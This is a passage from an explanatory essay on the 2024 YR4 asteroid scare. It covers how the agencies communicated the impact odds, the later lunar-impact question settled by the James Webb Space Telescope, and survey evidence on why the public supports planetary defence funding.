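The rise did not surprise the specialists. On 22 January the director of NASA's asteroid centre wrote that the odds might reach 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". At the peak, the two European centres put the chance at 2.8% and 2.3%. They used the same public observations as NASA but did their own calculations. This is a fairly good safeguard against the conflict of interest that worried Sommer, because an agency that exaggerated the odds to get a bigger budget would soon be found out.

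NASA's rules required it to tell other government agencies once the chance of an impact passed 1%. Its emails included the sentence "This is not an exercise." The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, notified the United Nations, which told its member states the next day. The network had never issued such a notification outside an exercise. A second group, which plans space missions, met on 5 February and decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in the spring before recommending anything.

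### What the public heard

NASA held back at first because it did not want to dramatize a threat that would probably vanish. The European Space Agency (ESA) released more information sooner, and advised its colleagues to point out that a 1% chance of impact also meant a 99% chance of a miss. NASA also asked other organizations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. An amateur published a fairly accurate one anyway. A newspaper then redrew it and wrongly added several countries to the path, and some smaller papers repeated the mistake.

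Borzych concludes that most of the coverage was factual and that the episode was generally a public relations success. But this was NASA's review of its own work, and it was based on articles and emails rather than on how readers felt. Carson Fuls, who directs an asteroid survey in Arizona, thought that much of the coverage had relied on scare tactics, but his view wasn't based on a measurement of fear either.

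Patrick Michel, who leads an ESA asteroid mission, told Scientific American that deflecting 2024 YR4 by 2032 was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He said experts didn't really tell the public this because they were fairly sure the risk would go away. Simulations suggested that a spacecraft like DART could safely deflect a 90-metre asteroid only if its small push had about ten years to take effect. Fewer than eight years remained.

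The silence did little harm, because the public could only wait in February 2025. It would have been harder to defend if the odds of impact had still been several per cent when the asteroid faded from view. The next good chance to observe the asteroid was in 2028, so people along the possible impact path, which included Lagos and Mumbai, would have lived with the uncertainty for years. Karl's advice to trust the public with information is most useful in that situation.

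### The Moon

By June 2025 the asteroid no longer threatened the Earth, but it could still hit the Moon. The region of uncertainty was about 70,000 km long and included the Moon, which is about 3,500 km across. The simple method used earlier gives a 5% chance of a lunar impact, and the official figure was 4.3%. A lunar impact would not have directly hurt anyone on the Earth, but debris might have damaged satellites or endangered astronauts.

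Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. A team then found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to see it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that the resulting images made the uncertainty more than 30 times smaller. The asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.

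### NASA's own lessons

The alarm might never have happened if astronomers had been able to use radar, which measures distance very precisely but works only while an asteroid is close. The staff of NASA's Goldstone radar in California were away for the holidays, and nobody yet knew that the object mattered. The giant Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have been as precise by 2 January as other telescopes were by May.

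Borzych therefore recommends faster alerts to radar operators and other observers when an asteroid reaches level 1. The report also suggests a web page of basic facts that NASA could publish without waiting for approval from senior managers. Planners should probably wait longer before designing deflection missions, because in exercises they had always begun at level 1, which turned out to be much too early.

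These improvements matter because alarms will probably become more frequent. NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope and the Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing telescopes. Experts' guesses for future level 1 alerts range from several a year to one a month. The new telescopes may also help settle many of these alarms. NEO Surveyor would probably have spotted 2024 YR4 a month or two earlier, while there was still plenty of time for radar observations.

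### Did news coverage build the programme?

If scares produce funding, funding should rise after them. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might hit it. They withdrew the warning within about a day, after finding the asteroid in old photographs. Two films about impacts opened that year, *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in July. Between the two premieres, NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across within ten years.

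The timing suggests that the publicity helped, but astronomers had proposed a similar search in 1992, so the plan did not come from the scare. The commitment also brought little money, and in 2009 NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on the search.

Spending then rose to about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. Only the doubling came after the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013, which may well have contributed to it. The earlier fivefold increase had other causes, probably including NASA's plan at the time to send astronauts to an asteroid.

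Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, report that NASA's planetary defence budget grew by more than 4,000% over a decade, to more than 41 times its original size. The percentage is so large partly because the budget started so small. The request for 2023 was $138 million, about 0.5% of NASA's total. Building spacecraft such as DART also makes the budget jump from year to year, so a single year's increase is poor evidence of a change in political support.

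The alarm over 2024 YR4 drew sympathetic remarks from politicians. At its height Jared Isaacman, then the nominee to lead NASA, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded", and a congressman later asked whether NASA should spend more on it. But The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that the White House was proposing deep cuts to NASA's science budget for 2026, with unclear effects on the asteroid programme. NEO Surveyor, which will cost $1.2 billion, was on schedule for launch as early as 2027, but its funding was not a result of the alarm, because NASA had confirmed the mission's budget in 2022.

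This history fits Kingdon's point about proposals that are ready before a crisis better than it fits the idea that each scare brings new money. A scare can help a plan along, but the largest projects grew out of years of work by astronomers and Congress's goal, set in the 2000s, of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m across.

### Why people support defence against an unlikely threat

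Americans have supported planetary defence for years without thinking an impact likely. In a 2018 Pew survey, nearly two-thirds called it a top priority for NASA, ranking it second among the agency's tasks. Melamed and colleagues also describe another survey from about the same time, in which people judged an asteroid impact the second least likely of 100 possible dangers. By July 2023 planetary defence had risen to first place in Pew's list, with 60% calling it a top priority, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon.

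These views are consistent, since a homeowner can insure against fire without expecting one. The questions also made support easy to express, because people were choosing among NASA's tasks and did not have to give up anything of their own. Approval barely changed between 2018 and 2023, although DART made headlines around the world in that time. Steady approval in two polls is evidence that support lasts, but not that news coverage created it.

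Melamed and colleagues surveyed 2,971 people in the United States and Britain in February 2023 to look for the reasons. About 35% wanted more spending on planetary defence, 53% wanted the same amount, and 12% wanted less. Respondents trusted scientists far more than any other source of information. People who trusted scientists less tended to think an impact was more likely, and people who thought an impact was more likely were slightly more supportive of spending, but trust in scientists itself had no clear link with support.

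The researchers treat "less than 1%" as the most accurate estimate of the chance of an impact in the respondent's lifetime, but more than half of respondents chose a higher figure. Some of them may have been right, depending on how big an impact they had in mind. By Chapman's figures, a 10-metre asteroid is almost certain to explode somewhere in the world during a normal lifetime.

### Experiments on missions and budgets

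In one experiment, respondents rated three imaginary deflection missions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral. The researchers randomly varied whether countries acted together, whether the spacecraft rammed the asteroid or carried a nuclear explosive, and whether it launched early or late. An early, multinational mission that rammed the asteroid received the highest average rating, 3.99.

| Change to the favourite mission | Effect on support | New average |
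|---|---|---|
| One country acts alone | −0.56 | 3.43 |
| Late launch | −0.59 | 3.41 |
| Nuclear explosive | −0.65 | 3.34 |
| Late launch and nuclear explosive | −1.23 | 2.76 |
| All three | −1.79 | 2.20 |

The estimates by Melamed and colleagues show that it takes two of the disliked features to push support below neutral, although they write that any one is enough. The mistake probably comes from averaging over all the missions with a given feature, such as a nuclear explosive, when many of them had another unpopular feature as well. A government that has to use a nuclear device because time is short could therefore apparently keep most of the public's support by acting with other countries and launching promptly.

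Respondents who preferred to launch early may not have considered false alarms. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* points out that an early mission is more likely to be wasted on one, while a late mission costs more and leaves less room for failure. In the example of the 100 asteroids, a government that launched whenever the odds reached 1% would send 100 missions for each real impact, compared with about 12 if it waited for 8%.

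A second experiment tested arguments for spending more on planetary defence. Some respondents read that it would help the economy, and others that it would help national security. The economic argument raised support by 0.14 points on a five-point scale and the security argument by 0.09, after adjusting for people's other views. Reading about what else the money could buy had no clear effect. Each argument was one sentence long, so a real campaign might have a larger effect, or opponents might argue against it.

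Respondents also divided an imaginary disaster budget at the start and end of the survey. They gave planetary defence about 10.5% of it at first and, on average, 3% more by the end, mostly at the expense of infectious disease. Melamed and colleagues see this as a sign that information increases support. But everyone had just spent several minutes answering questions about asteroids, and no comparison group answered questions about something else. Some people may have given more because they guessed what the researchers were interested in.

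The survey contains two rough measures of media exposure. People who had seen more films about impacts were slightly more supportive, but the correlation was only 0.17, so film-watching accounts for about 3% of the variation in support. Only 28% of respondents had heard of DART, five months after NASA crashed the spacecraft into an asteroid. They were also slightly more supportive, even after adjusting for their interest in space. In both cases, people may have come across the films or the news because they were already interested in the subject.
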